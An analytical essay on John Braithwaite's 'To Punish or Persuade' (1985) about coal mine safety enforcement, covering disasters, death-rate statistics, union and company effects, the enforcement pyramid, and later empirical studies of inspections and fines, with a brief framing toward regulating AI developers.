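# John Braithwaite's To Punish or Persuade (1985): coal mine safety enforcement and its lessons for regulating AI developers

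## The book and the dispute over how to enforce mine safety

*To Punish or Persuade: Enforcement of Coal Mine Safety*, by the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite (State University of New York Press, 1985), asks what a government should do about mining companies that break safety law. Inspectors can advise, negotiate and warn until the company fixes the hazard, or they can fine it, prosecute it and close the mine. Braithwaite argued that inspectors should try persuasion first and turn to tough punishment when a company takes advantage of it. *Responsive Regulation* (1992), which he wrote with the legal scholar Ian Ayres, gives his reason. Managers act sometimes for money and sometimes from a sense of responsibility, and a policy built on only one of those motives fails when the other is at work. Governments face a similar choice in enforcing safety at frontier AI developers, the companies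 that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

Braithwaite grew up in Ipswich, a coal town in Queensland. Before dawn on 31 July 1972, an explosion at the nearby Box Flat mine killed 17 men, and another died of his injuries nineteen months later, according to the Ipswich Historical Society. Eight of the dead belonged to a mines rescue brigade and had gone in to put out a fire or seal it off. According to the Mining and Energy Union, the fire had smouldered unseen over a weekend until the ventilation drew explosive gas across the flame. In *War Games*, a review of the book for *Multinational Monitor*, Elias (1984) quotes Braithwaite as having "expected one day to write an angry book about death in the mines", but describes the finished book as cooler and more academic.

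By then Braithwaite had spent some years on corporate crime. He had worked at the Australian Institute of Criminology, moved to the Australian National University, and written a book on crime in the pharmaceutical industry. He and the lawyer Brent Fisse had also interviewed executives of large corporations that had been through public scandals. Ayres and Braithwaite report that these executives cared deeply about their own and their company's reputation, even where the scandal had not seriously damaged profits. This finding is relevant to the mine study because it gave Braithwaite an early reason to doubt that companies respond only to financial loss.

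### How coal mines kill many people at once

The US Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), which inspects the country's mines, defines a mine disaster as an accident that kills five or more people. The United States had 18 coal mine disasters in 1907, including the explosion at Monongah, West Virginia, which killed 362 people. Beik, a historian of American mining communities, reports 617 US coal mine disasters between 1839 and 2001, of which 26 killed a hundred people or more.

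Most of the worst coal mine disasters were explosions. Coal seams give off methane, which miners call firedamp, and when enough of it mixes with air, a spark or open flame will set it off. The blast throws up coal dust from the floor and walls, which also burns, so an explosion that starts at one coal face can spread through a large part of the mine. Ventilation dilutes the methane, and crushed rock spread over the coal dust makes it harder to ignite. Fires kill mainly through smoke and carbon monoxide, which ventilation can carry to miners working far away. Floods happen when miners cut into old workings full of water. Waste heaps on the surface can also kill. In 1966, one at Aberfan in South Wales slid down a mountainside onto a school and killed 144 people, 116 of them children.

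Everyday deaths in coal mines have different causes from disasters. A handbook from the Industrial Workers of the World (IWW), a union, reproduces US figures for 1919, when 2,146 coal miners died. Falls of roof or coal face killed 1,015 of them, usually in ones and twos, while explosions of gas and dust killed 176, about 8 per cent. An inspectorate that aimed only to reduce total deaths would therefore have spent most of its effort on roof supports. Preventing disasters requires a different kind of attention, because they come from failures in systems that protect everyone in the mine, such as ventilation and dust control, and those systems can be in poor order for years before anyone dies.

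A dangerous event in a mine seldom becomes a catastrophe. *Major Coal-Mine Disasters in the United States* reports that the US Bureau of Mines investigated 480 mine fires between July 1952 and December 1961. Electricity had started most of them, and only one became a major fire. A company could have a fire, lose nobody and conclude that its precautions were adequate. Mitsui described its Ariake mine as the safest in Japan before the fire there in 1984, which began when friction ignited pieces of coal caught in a conveyor belt, according to Multinational Monitor (1984). Police investigators charged the company with negligence. This is difficult for inspectors because the best time to act is while the company can still point to a clean record.

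### The case for each style around 1980

In this debate, persuasion means using advice, negotiation and warnings to get a hazard fixed without a penalty. Punishment covers fines, prosecution, closure orders and the loss of a licence. The sociologist Albert Reiss named the two outlooks "compliance" and "deterrence" in 1980. Ayres and Braithwaite recall that most regulators belonged to the compliance camp and most scholars of regulation to the deterrence camp. The scholars suspected regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees, while the regulators thought the scholars had no idea how to get results.

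Supporters of punishment argue that safety work costs money and slows production, so a company that expects nothing worse than advice has a reason to wait for an inspection and fix only what the inspector finds. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes had argued more generally, long before, that laws should be written with the bad man in mind, since he will evade them if he can.

Braithwaite had also argued, in *The Limits of Economism in Controlling Harmful Corporate Conduct* (1982), that deterrence, rehabilitation and incapacitation had considerable force against corporate crime, even though they had largely lost credibility as ways of controlling ordinary crime. In the coal book, according to Elias's summary, he argues that deterrence should work against corporate offenders because they have a great deal to lose in status, employment and money.

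A methane explosion at the Appin colliery in New South Wales killed 14 men in 1979, and the case supported the suspicion of capture. Hopkins (1989), in *Crime Without Punishment*, found that investigations revealed many breaches of the safety regulations, yet no company official was prosecuted, although management had been willing to prosecute workers for offences such as riding on the coal conveyors. Hopkins concluded that the inspectors had gradually adopted the company's point of view until they could hardly enforce the law. His study came out after Braithwaite's book, but it describes the kind of inspectorate that supporters of deterrence had in mind, and it is the best evidence here that persuasion can decline into inaction.

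The defenders of persuasion had a good practical case. Prosecution is slow and expensive, and an inspectorate that prefers it will, as Ayres and Braithwaite put it, "spend more time in court than in mines". Companies under threat of penalties look for loopholes. The state then writes narrower rules to close them, and inspectors end up checking simple, visible violations while the deeper faults that lead to coal mining disasters go unexamined. Detailed rules also fall behind where technology and working conditions change quickly.

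Ayres and Braithwaite also argue that managers who take their duty to workers seriously feel insulted when an inspector treats them as crooks, and respond by making less voluntary effort. They cite Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan, who argued in 1982 that heavy use of penalties leads companies to organise resistance and teach one another how to fight the agency.

The limited hard evidence did not settle the dispute. Before Congress passed the Coal Mine Health and Safety Act of 1969, one opponent argued that the bill was pointless because two former directors of the Bureau of Mines had said that laws would not reduce the accident rate. The Cry Wolf Project, which collects past objections to regulation, records this argument and summarises a 1977 study of the Act's effects, *Underground Coal Mining Accidents and Government Enforcement of Safety Regulations*. The study found that the stronger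 inspectorate created by the Act had lowered the rates of death and of both disabling and lesser injuries, but that the fines appeared to have a negligible effect.

That result contradicts the claim that law makes no difference, but it does little to settle whether persuasion or punishment works better. Inspectors under the 1969 Act gave advice and could also order miners out of a dangerous area, so their success could support either approach. The fines may have failed because fines do not work on mining companies or because these were too small to notice. An abstract of the book from Prison Fellowship International suggests that Braithwaite leaned towards the second explanation. According to the abstract, he wanted penalties varied enough to command attention, because a predictable fine becomes "a routine royalty on production".

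### The national systems

The United States had moved furthest towards punishment. Early in the century, the federal government mostly did research. Brnich and Kowalski-Trakofker, in *Underground Coal Mine Disasters 1900–2010*, trace the founding of the Bureau of Mines in 1910 to the deadly explosions of the preceding decade. The 1969 Act required four federal inspections a year at every underground coal mine, made a money penalty compulsory for every violation and added criminal penalties for wilful ones. The Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977 brought other kinds of mine under the same law and moved enforcement from the Department of the Interior to the Department of Labor, where MSHA began work in 1978. The 1977 Act, as quoted in an IWW article on later disasters, calls the miner the industry's "most precious resource".

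Britain nationalised its coal industry in 1947 and ran it through the National Coal Board, so its mines inspectorate dealt mainly with one public employer, while American inspectors dealt with a great many private ones. Elias reports that Britain used punitive sanctions less and less after nationalisation while the United States used them more, although deaths fell in both countries. This is a poor natural experiment on enforcement style because the countries also differed in mine ownership and union strength, and Braithwaite himself looked for explanations other than the sanctions.

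In Australia the states regulate mines, and their inspectors worked largely by persuasion. Quinlan, Matthews and Bohle record that coal miners in New South Wales also won the legal right in 1876 to appoint their own check inspectors, only the second such right in the world, though employers in the Bulli district intimidated the men appointed and the system stayed weak there for years. In 1985, the same year as the coal book, Braithwaite and the criminologist Peter Grabosky published *Occupational Health and Safety Enforcement in Australia*, a wider report on the country's inspectorates. In it they thank the agencies that helped them and name a single exception, the New South Wales Department of Industrial Relations. Their fuller 1986 study, *Of Manners Gentle*, covered Australian business regulators of many kinds. Its main finding, as Scott summarises it in *The regulatory state and beyond*,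 was that the agencies relied mostly on education, advice and persuasion, and kept formal sanctions for egregious or persistent breaches.

Japan, France and Belgium have a smaller part. The publisher's description, carried on the book site Literal, lists all three among the countries the book examines, but Elias's review discusses only Britain, the United States and Australia. In Japan, the ministry that enforced mine safety had conflicting duties. MSHA describes a Mine Safety Law, enforced by the Ministry of International Trade and Industry, that obliged owners to employ safety staff and set up safety committees. *Multinational Monitor* noted after the Ariake fire that the same ministry had been trying to raise coal output. A post-war study by the International Labour Organization (ILO) found that France and Belgium had workmen's inspectors, who examined mines on behalf of their fellow miners,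 in addition to state officers.

### How the book argues

The book has two parts. The first examines 39 mine disasters, 19 of them in the United States since 1960, and the five American coal producers with the strongest safety records: Bethlehem Steel, Consolidation Coal, Island Creek Coal, Old Ben Coal and U.S. Steel. For statistical evidence, it uses national accident records and a comparison of unionised with non-unionised mines. The second part's four chapters explain what punishment and persuasion can each do and develop a model for combining them.

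Braithwaite also did fieldwork, interviewing executives and watching inspectors and companies deal with each other. According to Ayres and Braithwaite, he repeatedly saw a mine's safety director take the inspector aside, describe a hazard that head office considered too expensive to fix, and suggest that head office would pay if the inspector insisted. A statistical comparison of countries would not have revealed this. These conversations suggest that the company an inspector faces is often several people who want different things.

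Studying disasters can show what went wrong in the mines that blew up, but not how many other mines had the same faults and came to no harm. Picking companies for their good records has the opposite problem, since a practice common to all five might be just as common among companies with bad records. The two sets of cases partly check each other. If the safest companies took care over the same things that the disaster mines neglected, there is much stronger reason to think those things affect safety than either set would give alone.

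Braithwaite held that safer mines tend to be more productive, but he accepted that some safety rules reduce output. Elias reports that he proposed dropping such a rule if it prevents fewer deaths and injuries than the lost productivity causes. This test avoids putting a price on a life because it compares deaths and injuries on both sides, but it requires an estimate of how lost output leads to deaths, which is far harder to obtain than an accident count.

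Braithwaite's Australian National University profile says he is now best known for his work on restorative justice and on responsive regulation, the theory that a regulator should escalate or relax its response according to how a firm behaves. Accounts of responsive regulation often leave out his study of coal mines. Scott, for example, begins with a 1982 article in which Braithwaite proposed that companies write their own safety rules and the state approve and enforce them. Scott then discusses *Of Manners Gentle* and credits the collaboration with Ayres for the enforcement pyramid, which ranks responses from persuasion at the base to the most severe sanctions at the tip. But Ayres and Braithwaite date the pyramid earlier, to *To Punish or Persuade*. Their 1992 book added a game-theoretic argument for a policy that Braithwaite had first reached by studying mines and the people who ran and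 inspected them.

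## What disasters, national records and the safest companies showed

### Violations in the 39 disasters

Braithwaite studied 39 disasters, most of them in the United States, Britain and Australia. He relied on official inquiries to decide whether the company had broken the law and whether the breach contributed to the disaster. Braithwaite and Grabosky report that inquiries found serious safety violations at 33 of the mines. In 25 cases the violations caused the disaster, were among its causes, or made it worse. Only two inquiries concluded that the company had a basically good compliance system and that no improvement to it could have prevented the disaster.

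Elias reports that violations caused the deaths in 25 disasters, which is slightly too strong. Braithwaite's category would also include a case where gas ignited through nobody's fault but the explosion spread through coal dust the operator had neglected to treat, killing miners who would otherwise have survived. It probably should include such a case, because fatal accidents seldom have one cause. A review of 47 later mine deaths, published by the Queensland Parliament, found "few smoking guns" and rarely a single significant cause.

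Violations seem to cause a smaller share of ordinary injuries than of disasters. Braithwaite and Grabosky cite American studies estimating that violations cause 10 to 30 per cent of workplace injuries. They concluded that employers' offences may explain a minority of minor injuries, such as strained backs, but a majority of deaths and other serious incidents. Part of that gap may arise because violations are more likely to come to light in a public inquiry, with witnesses and engineers, than in the form filled in for a strained back.

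Like any sample of disasters, Braithwaite's leaves out mines whose operators broke the law without a disaster following. Breaches were common. In 1983 the Queensland Mines Department tested 1,095 samples of stone dust, the crushed rock spread over coal dust, and 35 per cent failed the legal standard.

Disaster reports alone can't establish whether mines in violation were more likely to have disasters, because they don't show how common violations were across all mines. Suppose, for illustration, that 35 per cent of all mines were in serious violation at any one time. Finding violations at 33 of 39 disaster mines would then imply that a mine in violation was about ten times as likely to have a disaster as one that complied. If the figure were 85 per cent, the same finding would imply no difference in risk.

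The 25 cases in which inquiries linked a violation to the deaths are less exposed to this problem. If investigators establish that untreated dust carried the flame through a mine, then treating the dust would have saved lives there, even if many other operators neglected theirs without a disaster. That is a good reason to enforce the law, but it is much less help in predicting which mine will explode next. It also doesn't show whether fining operators or persuading them is the better way to get the dust treated.

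### Aberfan and Appin

The waste heap that buried the school at Aberfan in 1966 stood in an area where, according to Elias, such slides were common. The disaster fits Braithwaite's description of coal mine disasters as "patterned, predictable events which are therefore eminently preventable". But the people who could have acted did not see the danger. The inquiry had to sort out the responsibilities of the National Coal Board, the miners' union, the mines inspector, the borough council and several others. They had shared a belief that waste heaps were safe and that the dangers of mining lay elsewhere.

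The Coal Board owned the heap at Aberfan. Its chairman, Lord Robens, reached the village a day late and announced that the slide had nothing to do with the Board, although nobody had yet briefed him on the cause, according to the British safety magazine SHP. An inspectorate that depended on the employer for its facts would have started with that answer. Aberfan is awkward evidence in a debate about punishment and persuasion, because an inspector who thinks a hazard is harmless will neither advise the company about it nor prosecute. Somebody first had to take the earlier slides seriously.

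An explosion at the Appin mine killed 14 men in 1979. A safety lamp carried by a deputy, or foreman, was first suspected as the cause, but Judge Goran, who reported on the explosion, rejected that explanation. He found that methane had ignited in a fan's starter box, according to AMSJ, an Australian mine safety magazine. The flame then travelled along the ventilation tubing to a larger body of gas at the closed end of a short tunnel. His finding shifted attention from the deputy's lamp to the state of the mine's equipment and air.

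Hopkins argued that the industry and the government both saw safety law as a set of duties for workers. The prosecution figures support him. Braithwaite and Grabosky, using a count by Hopkins and Parnell, report that company officials in New South Wales coal mines faced nine prosecutions from 1966 to 1978. Over the same period, mine managements prosecuted their own miners about 56 times, with an average fine of $23. Officials at the state's Mines Department said in 1982 that managements had stopped prosecuting miners.

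New South Wales did use punishment before Appin, but mostly against the people with the least control over ventilation. The case is a strong criticism of that practice but weaker evidence that prosecuting managers would have prevented the explosion, because Hopkins studied only one mine, where a disaster had already happened.

### Quinlan's study of repeated causes

Later evidence supports Braithwaite's claim that disasters follow patterns. Quinlan (2015), in *Disasters in high hazard workplaces are ‘predictable and preventable’*, describes a review of official investigations into 23 fatal mine incidents between 1992 and 2011 in Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. He identified ten recurring causes, including poor engineering and maintenance, warnings that managers ignored, production pressure, weak auditing and failures by the regulator. Almost every incident had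 at least three of these causes, and well over half had five or more. The Pike River explosion, which killed 29 miners in New Zealand in 2010, had all ten.

Quinlan included single deaths as well as disasters. Quinlan (2016), a conference talk, covered a slightly larger set of 24 incidents, of which 15 killed three or more people and nine killed one. The same management failures turned up in both groups. This qualifies the earlier contrast between everyday deaths and disasters. A roof fall and a gas explosion have different physical causes, but similar neglect can lead to either. Quinlan still warns against treating a low injury rate as protection against catastrophe. Many of the companies he studied had concentrated on minor injuries and personal behaviour, and wrongly assumed that this also made disasters less likely.

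His sample, like Braithwaite's, is limited to fatal incidents. The ten causes are also so broad that a patient investigator could probably find three of them at a mine with no deaths.

He has better evidence from what happened after reform. An explosion at the Moura No. 2 mine in 1994 was the third disaster in Queensland's Moura district in twenty years, and the state used the inquiry's findings as the template for overhauling its mine safety law. In the late 1990s Queensland and New South Wales strengthened their inspectorates, required companies to have safety management systems, and gave workers' representatives most of the functions of government inspectors. Quinlan reported in 2015 that neither state had had a mine disaster since, although mining had expanded substantially. That is encouraging, but the Moura district had gone eleven years between its first two disasters, so a long period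 without one can also be luck. And because the states made so many changes at once, their record cannot show which change mattered.

### National death rates

Elias reports that American coal mining deaths fell from 3,241 in 1907 to 70 in 1983. This 46-fold fall greatly overstates how much safer the work became.

One reason is that the starting year, 1907, was unusual. Large accidents killed soft-coal miners at more than three times the 1906 rate, according to data Fishback compiled in *Underground accidents in the bituminous coal industry*, and accounted for 899 of the year's 2,364 soft-coal deaths. Small accidents killed miners at almost the same rate as in 1906, about 16.5 for every 10 million hours worked.

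The other reason is that the industry came to use far less labour. MSHA puts the coal death rate in 1980 at .0587 for every 200,000 hours, or about 2.9 for every 10 million. Fishback's rate for 1907 is 26.6, so the risk per hour fell roughly ninefold from that year, and between six- and sevenfold from 1906. These comparisons are approximate because Fishback counted only underground soft-coal mines, while MSHA's rate covers the whole coal industry. The CDC, the US public health agency, found a similar gap between the fall in deaths and the fall in the death rate for American mining of all kinds. Between 1911–15 and 1996–97, yearly deaths fell about 37-fold and the death rate about 13-fold.

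The number of deaths can fall while each miner's risk of dying rises, so the count alone can give a false impression of progress in enforcement. According to MSHA's *Coal Fatalities for 1900 Through 2025*, 396 American coal miners died in 1954 and 289 in 1962, a fall of 27 per cent. But the workforce shrank from 283,705 to 161,286, so a miner's yearly risk of death rose from about 140 in 100,000 to about 179.

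Death rates also fell a great deal in both countries. *Changing Communities and Collieries*, a history of the coalfields, credits British nationalisation with halving the death rate in the 1950s and 1960s. In the United States, the death rate in MSHA's figures fell by about 70 per cent between 1970 and 1980, the decade after Congress made penalties compulsory. Some of that fall may reflect a shift towards surface mining, which is safer than underground mining.

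The British record shows that an industry can become much safer while its inspectors punish less. But the American rate fell fastest after the law became tougher, which suggests that punishment can also help.

### Unions and company size

Braithwaite settled on two explanations that would cover both countries, strong unions and large companies. A union can protect a miner who refuses dangerous work and put pressure on a company between inspections. *Changing Communities and Collieries* supports him on unions. It describes mines as more dangerous in the 1920s and 1930s, when private owners kept out forceful union representatives, and attributes the later improvement to unions gaining a stronger voice under public ownership.

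The only American evidence Elias reports is that 70 per cent of mining deaths in 1981 happened in non-union mines. This means little without the share of miners who worked in those mines, which his review does not give. If non-union mines employed 70 per cent of miners, the risk was the same in both groups. If they employed half, a non-union miner was 2.3 times as likely to die as a union miner. Deaths per hour worked would be a better measure, and a fair comparison would also have to match mines by size and type. One year of deaths is also a small sample.

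Braithwaite observed that safety improved when large corporations took over small mines. He thought this happened because a takeover brought the worst mines up to a common standard, much as the National Coal Board had imposed one standard on British pits, and not because big companies were especially virtuous. Later American figures partly fit his account, since larger underground coal mines had lower death rates between 1988 and 1997. But those figures compare mines by size, not by owner, and a small mine stays small when a large company buys it. Larger mines may also have been safer because they had better equipment or a full-time safety staff.

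Braithwaite's argument about size works only if the buyer's own standard is good, because a large company can also spread a low standard. Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia, for example, exploded in 2010 and killed 29 miners. A news item published with Quinlan's article quotes the president of the mineworkers' union, who said that 52 people had died on Massey property under one chief executive and that no other company had half as many deaths in that time.

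Nationalisation gave British miners a single employer and a stronger union at the same time, so the British record cannot show how much each contributed to mine safety.

### What the five companies had in common

According to Elias, Braithwaite found that the five American companies with the best safety records made safety a high priority throughout the company and had adequate procedures for training and planning. Their safety inspectors reported to someone other than the managers whose work they checked, and everyone knew who was accountable for what.

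The reporting line probably matters because an inspector who reports to the mine manager has to criticise the person who decides his promotion and has a production target to meet. If he reports to someone outside the mine, he can recommend stopping work without asking permission from the manager, who would lose output.

Without clear accountability, each manager can say after an accident that the decision belonged to somebody else. Braithwaite and Grabosky admired a 1982 New South Wales law that tried to prevent this. A mine employee could demand that an instruction compromising safety be put in writing, and a superior who refused committed an offence. A manager who believed that an instruction would harm safety had to block it until the sender confirmed it in writing. An executive who wanted to cut the safety budget would therefore leave a signed record.

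The same law gave mine owners a defence if they had taken no part in running the mine. The defence was meant to stop owners from interfering with the manager's judgment, but it also gave head office a reason to know as little as possible. In the five American companies, safety was a priority for the whole corporation. This looks like the better model, especially since Braithwaite had seen safety directors struggle to get money for repairs from head office.

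Without a comparison group of companies with poor records, it is hard to tell which of these practices mattered. For example, the 1977 Act required every American operator to train new miners, so having a training programme could not explain why these five did better. Two of the five, Bethlehem Steel and U.S. Steel, were steelmakers that mined coal for their own furnaces, and they may have faced different commercial pressures from companies that depended on selling coal.

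Gunningham and Sinclair later studied ten Australian coal mines belonging to three companies, using interviews and the companies' safety data. In *A Cluster of Mistrust*, they identified characteristics that went with mistrust between workers and management, and examined how these harmed safety. *Culture Eats Systems for Breakfast* compares five mines that had the same owner but different safety records. Because all five had the same head office, corporate policy alone could not account for the differences. If the safest American companies had similar variation among their mines, a list of corporate practices would explain only part of their success.

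*Culture Eats Systems for Breakfast* gives great weight to the culture of each mine. Quinlan distrusts that kind of explanation because he thinks talk of a shared safety culture hides decisions made by particular people, usually about money and production. The disagreement matters in practice because an inspector can order a company to change a reporting line or repair a fan, but has no obvious way to make people trust the company.

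### Safety and productivity

Braithwaite concluded from production figures that safety and productivity go together. Elias reports that the most productive mines in the book had the lowest accident rates, and that tougher safety standards went with higher output and fewer lost work hours. A roof fall stops production, and a manager who plans ventilation well may plan other work well too.

Other factors could explain the association, so it does not show that making a mine safer will make it more productive. A thick, level seam under a strong roof is both easier and safer to dig, and new machinery can raise output while moving people away from the coal face. According to the Cry Wolf Project's summary, the 1977 study of the American mine safety Act found that speeding up production raised injury rates. Both findings can be true, because well-run mines may be safer and more productive than badly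 run ones, while any given mine becomes more dangerous when its managers push for more coal.

Tougher enforcement may reduce output as well as injuries. *Workplace Safety and Worker Productivity* (2020) examines American coal mines before and after inspectors cited them for a "flagrant" violation, a category that Congress created in 2006 with penalties of up to $220,000. After a citation, injuries fell by 20 per cent and productivity fell by 6 per cent. The lost output was worth 1.3 times the savings from fewer injuries. Some of the fall in injuries might have happened anyway, since inspectors are most likely to cite a mine when conditions there are unusually bad. Across American underground coal mines, accident rates and productivity both fell between 2000 and 2014 while penalties rose.

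The flagrant-violation penalties therefore cost more than they saved in purely financial terms. The result is different under Braithwaite's rule for dropping a regulation, which counts deaths and injuries on both sides. Lost productivity harms miners most directly through longer exposure, because a less productive mine needs more hours of work to produce the same amount of coal.

If productivity falls by 6 per cent, mining the same amount of coal takes about 6.4 per cent more time. If the 20 per cent fall in injuries applies to each hour worked, injuries per ton of coal still fall by about 15 per cent, and the penalties pass his test comfortably. Productivity would have to drop by 20 per cent before the extra hours cancelled the gain. This calculation leaves out any harm that more expensive coal might do elsewhere in the economy. It also leaves out most of the benefit of preventing disasters,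 which are too rare to show up reliably in a comparison of injuries before and after a citation.

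## The case for mixing persuasion with punishment, and later tests of it

Tough penalties can reduce harm overall, but an inspectorate still has to decide when to use them. Braithwaite thought that persuasion and punishment each fail alone, and that each works better when inspectors can use both.

### Why inspectors need both

An inspectorate that relies on punishment alone uses up time and loses goodwill, as the defenders of persuasion had argued. When Braithwaite later studied nursing homes, an administrator complained to him that a punitive agency's inspectors always assumed the worst. Ayres and Braithwaite connect such complaints with more than 50 psychological studies, in which rewards, deadlines and surveillance often weakened people's motivation once they were removed. Much of the research in this field used children and students, so it is only suggestive about mining companies.

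Persuasion alone fails with companies that gain from delay, because an inspector who can only advise cannot penalize them for waiting. Langbein and Kerwin showed in 1985 that a rational firm may hold out even when the law would be worth obeying, because negotiating postpones the cost of compliance and may win concessions.

The threat of punishment also protects companies that would comply anyway from being undercut by those that cheat. Chester Bowles, who helped run American price controls in the Second World War, thought 20 per cent of firms would obey any rule and 5 per cent would try to evade it. He thought the other 75 per cent would probably obey, but only if they believed the government would punish the 5 per cent. These figures are an administrator's impression, but they suggest why a few prosecutions might matter to firms that are never prosecuted.

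Persuasion also helps punishment by bringing in information. Ayres and Braithwaite report that inspectors who act like tough law enforcers learn little, while friendly ones hear about hazards and are shown the files that prove managers knew about them. An inspector can use that evidence against head office. But employees have less reason to risk talking to an agency that never punishes anyone.

### Four stages for an industry, and a pyramid for each firm

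Braithwaite's book sets out four ways for a government to regulate a whole industry, from least to most intrusive. The first is voluntary self-regulation, in which companies write and police their own safety rules. If the industry abuses that freedom, the government moves to enforced self-regulation. Each company still writes its own rules, but the government must approve them and will enforce them if the company fails to. American coal operators already did something similar when they drafted ventilation and roof-control plans for their own mines, which federal officials then approved.

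Enforced self-regulation lets the rules fit a particular mine and change as the mine does. Its weak point is official approval of the company's plan, because the company usually knows more about its mine than the official does and can propose rules that are easy to meet.

At the third stage, command regulation with discretion, the government writes the rules and inspectors decide which violations to punish. At the fourth, inspectors must penalize every violation. Ayres and Braithwaite compare this last stage to an army burning the bridges behind it to convince the enemy that it will not retreat. Congress had put the US coal industry at this stage in 1969 by making penalties compulsory. In Braithwaite's scheme it is a last resort, and a government that starts there has no tougher stage left to threaten the industry with.

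The enforcement pyramid that Ayres and Braithwaite drew in 1992 applies to a single firm. An inspector begins with persuasion and then sends a warning letter. If the firm does not comply, the agency can impose a civil fine, then prosecute, then suspend the firm's licence or close the plant for a time, and finally revoke the licence. An agency can take one bad operator to the top while the rest of the industry continues to regulate itself. The four stages of regulation for the whole industry give the other operators a reason to help, because a company that disgraces the industry may bring stricter regulation on all of them.

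The steps in between matter because a regulator with only one drastic power can rarely use it. Ayres and Braithwaite give the example of an agency whose only real sanction is to take a television station off the air. Politicians and the public would not accept that for an ordinary offence, so the station can ignore the threat.

### How a fine becomes a royalty

An invented example shows what escalation adds. Suppose proper ventilation costs a mine $100,000 a quarter. An inspector visits once a quarter, has a 50 per cent chance of noticing inadequate ventilation, and fines the operator $10,000 whenever it is noticed. The expected fine is 0.5 × $10,000, or $5,000 a quarter, so the operator saves an average of $95,000 a quarter by breaking the law.

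Braithwaite objected to penalties that become a routine royalty on production, because a company can budget for them and keep digging. A royalty is what a mining company pays the owner of the minerals for each ton it digs, and the fine in this example works the same way. At these odds of detection, the fine would have to exceed $200,000 before compliance became cheaper.

Now suppose the first time the inspector finds the fault, the operator gets a warning and two weeks to fix it. The inspector knows where to look on the next visit, so is certain to notice if the fault is still there. If it is, the operator pays the $10,000 fine and gets another two weeks. If the fault remains after that, the inspector closes the mine until the ventilation works, which costs $1 million in lost output.

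Two weeks without proper ventilation saves the operator about $15,000. It might therefore ignore the warning and pay one fine, since it would still be $5,000 ahead, but it would not risk $1 million to save another $15,000. The operator fixes the ventilation within about a month of the first finding, and the inspector never has to close the mine.

This calculation also exposes two weaknesses. With a 50 per cent chance of detection, the operator continues the violation for two quarters on average before the first warning, and keeps the $200,000 it saved. If it can reform, earn forgiveness and start again with a fresh warning, it can do the same again. To prevent this, Ayres and Braithwaite borrow a rule from the political theorist Robert Goodin, "Forgive but never forget", under which the response to a second offence should start further up the pyramid.

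The other weakness is credibility. If the operator thinks there is only a 1 in 100 chance that the inspector will close the mine, the expected cost of closure is $10,000. That is less than the $15,000 the operator saves by waiting, so the violation continues.

### Scholz's repeated game

The political scientist John Scholz reached a similar policy in 1984 by a different method, modelling regulation as a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if neither does. In his example of sulphur pollution, which Ayres and Braithwaite reproduce, the firm wants to spend as little as possible and the agency wants as much sulphur removed as possible.

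| | Agency is flexible | Agency enforces every rule |
|---|---|---|
| Firm cooperates | Firm pays $2 million; 100 tons removed | Firm pays $4 million; 125 tons removed |
| Firm evades | Firm pays $1 million; 50 tons removed | Firm pays $3 million; 75 tons removed |

If they meet only once, the firm saves $1 million by evading, whichever policy the agency chooses, and the agency removes 25 more tons by enforcing every rule. The firm therefore ends up paying $3 million, and 75 tons are removed. Both would be better off cooperating, because the firm would pay $2 million and 100 tons would be removed.

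This can change when the firm and the agency meet repeatedly, if the agency plays tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying whatever the firm did last time. A firm that evades once saves $1 million now, but in the next round the agency enforces every rule, and the firm must pay $4 million instead of $2 million to win back the agency's cooperation. The extra $2 million is twice what the firm saved, so it should cooperate if it gives the next round more than half the weight of the present one.

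That condition suits a mine that expects inspectors back every quarter for decades much better than one that is nearly exhausted, because an operator about to leave has little to lose in later rounds. The model also treats the firm as a single calculating person, whereas Braithwaite had watched safety directors and head offices work against each other.

Braithwaite's and Scholz's theories give different reasons for leniency. In Braithwaite's *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* (1990), he explained that Scholz's agency forgives a reformed firm because this puts cooperation in the firm's interest, whereas Braithwaite himself wanted forgiveness to strengthen managers' commitment to obeying the law. He thought a policy was more likely to be sound if it worked under both accounts of human motives. He also criticised Scholz for assuming that companies and regulators have equal power,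 and admitted that his own theory did not explain how agencies come to adopt one strategy or another.

Braithwaite's comment added the idea of the "Benign Big Gun", an agency with enormous powers that it almost never uses. He had found a group of these in a survey of 96 Australian regulators, including the Reserve Bank, which could take over banks, and oil and gas regulators, which could halt production on a rig. The survey showed that powerful regulators often hold back from using their powers, but it did not show that companies obey them, because he had no good measure of whether the agencies achieved their aims.

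### What happened when inspections and fines increased

Gray and Scholz (1989), in *A Behavioral Approach to Compliance*, tested how factories respond to enforcement, using injury and inspection records for 6,842 American manufacturing plants from 1979 to 1985. In their main results, a 10 per cent increase in inspections with penalties reduced injuries that made a worker lose at least a day of work by 1.61 per cent, which their abstract rounds up to 2 per cent. A 10 per cent increase in the average fine reduced these injuries by only about 0.9 per cent.

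The 1993 journal article on the same plants gives a much larger figure, a 22 per cent fall in injuries over the few years after an inspection with a penalty. The two figures are compatible because the larger one applies to a plant that inspectors have just penalised, while the smaller one applies to all the plants when the agency inspects slightly more.

Accidents also tend to fall after an unusually bad year even without inspections. In these plants, 94 per cent of an unexplained rise disappeared within three years. An inspector who always arrived after a bad year would therefore look effective even if the visit did nothing. Gray and Scholz accounted for this tendency in their model, which makes their estimate more believable.

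They think inspections work mainly by drawing managers' attention to safety. The effect of fines may also be small simply because a 10 per cent increase came to about $70, which few managers would change their plans over at plants that employed 523 people on average. The plants were also unusually large and often inspected, so the results may not apply to small firms.

The best evidence from mining comes from two changes in American policy in 2007. In April, MSHA sharply increased its fines. In one official example, the average fine at a Peabody coal mine would have risen from $68 to $586. In October, the agency announced that it would carry out every inspection the law required, which it had previously failed to do. Inspectors worked nearly 190,000 hours of overtime in the following financial year.

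Gmeiner and Gmeiner (2022), in *Regulation Enforcement*, used mine records from 2004 to 2009 to separate the effects of the two changes. They found no improvement in safety after the fines went up. After the inspection drive, accidents fell at mines whose local office had increased its inspections most. They estimate that by the end of 2009 accidents were about 40 per cent lower at the surface mines in this group and 20 per cent lower at the underground mines.

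The 20 per cent estimate for underground mines is less secure than it looks because it depends heavily on what would have happened without the inspection drive. In the raw figures, accidents per underground mine fell by about 9 per cent where inspections increased most and by about 12 per cent elsewhere. Gmeiner and Gmeiner reasonably argue that the mines elsewhere were already improving before 2007, while those with the largest increases in inspections began to improve only after the inspections.

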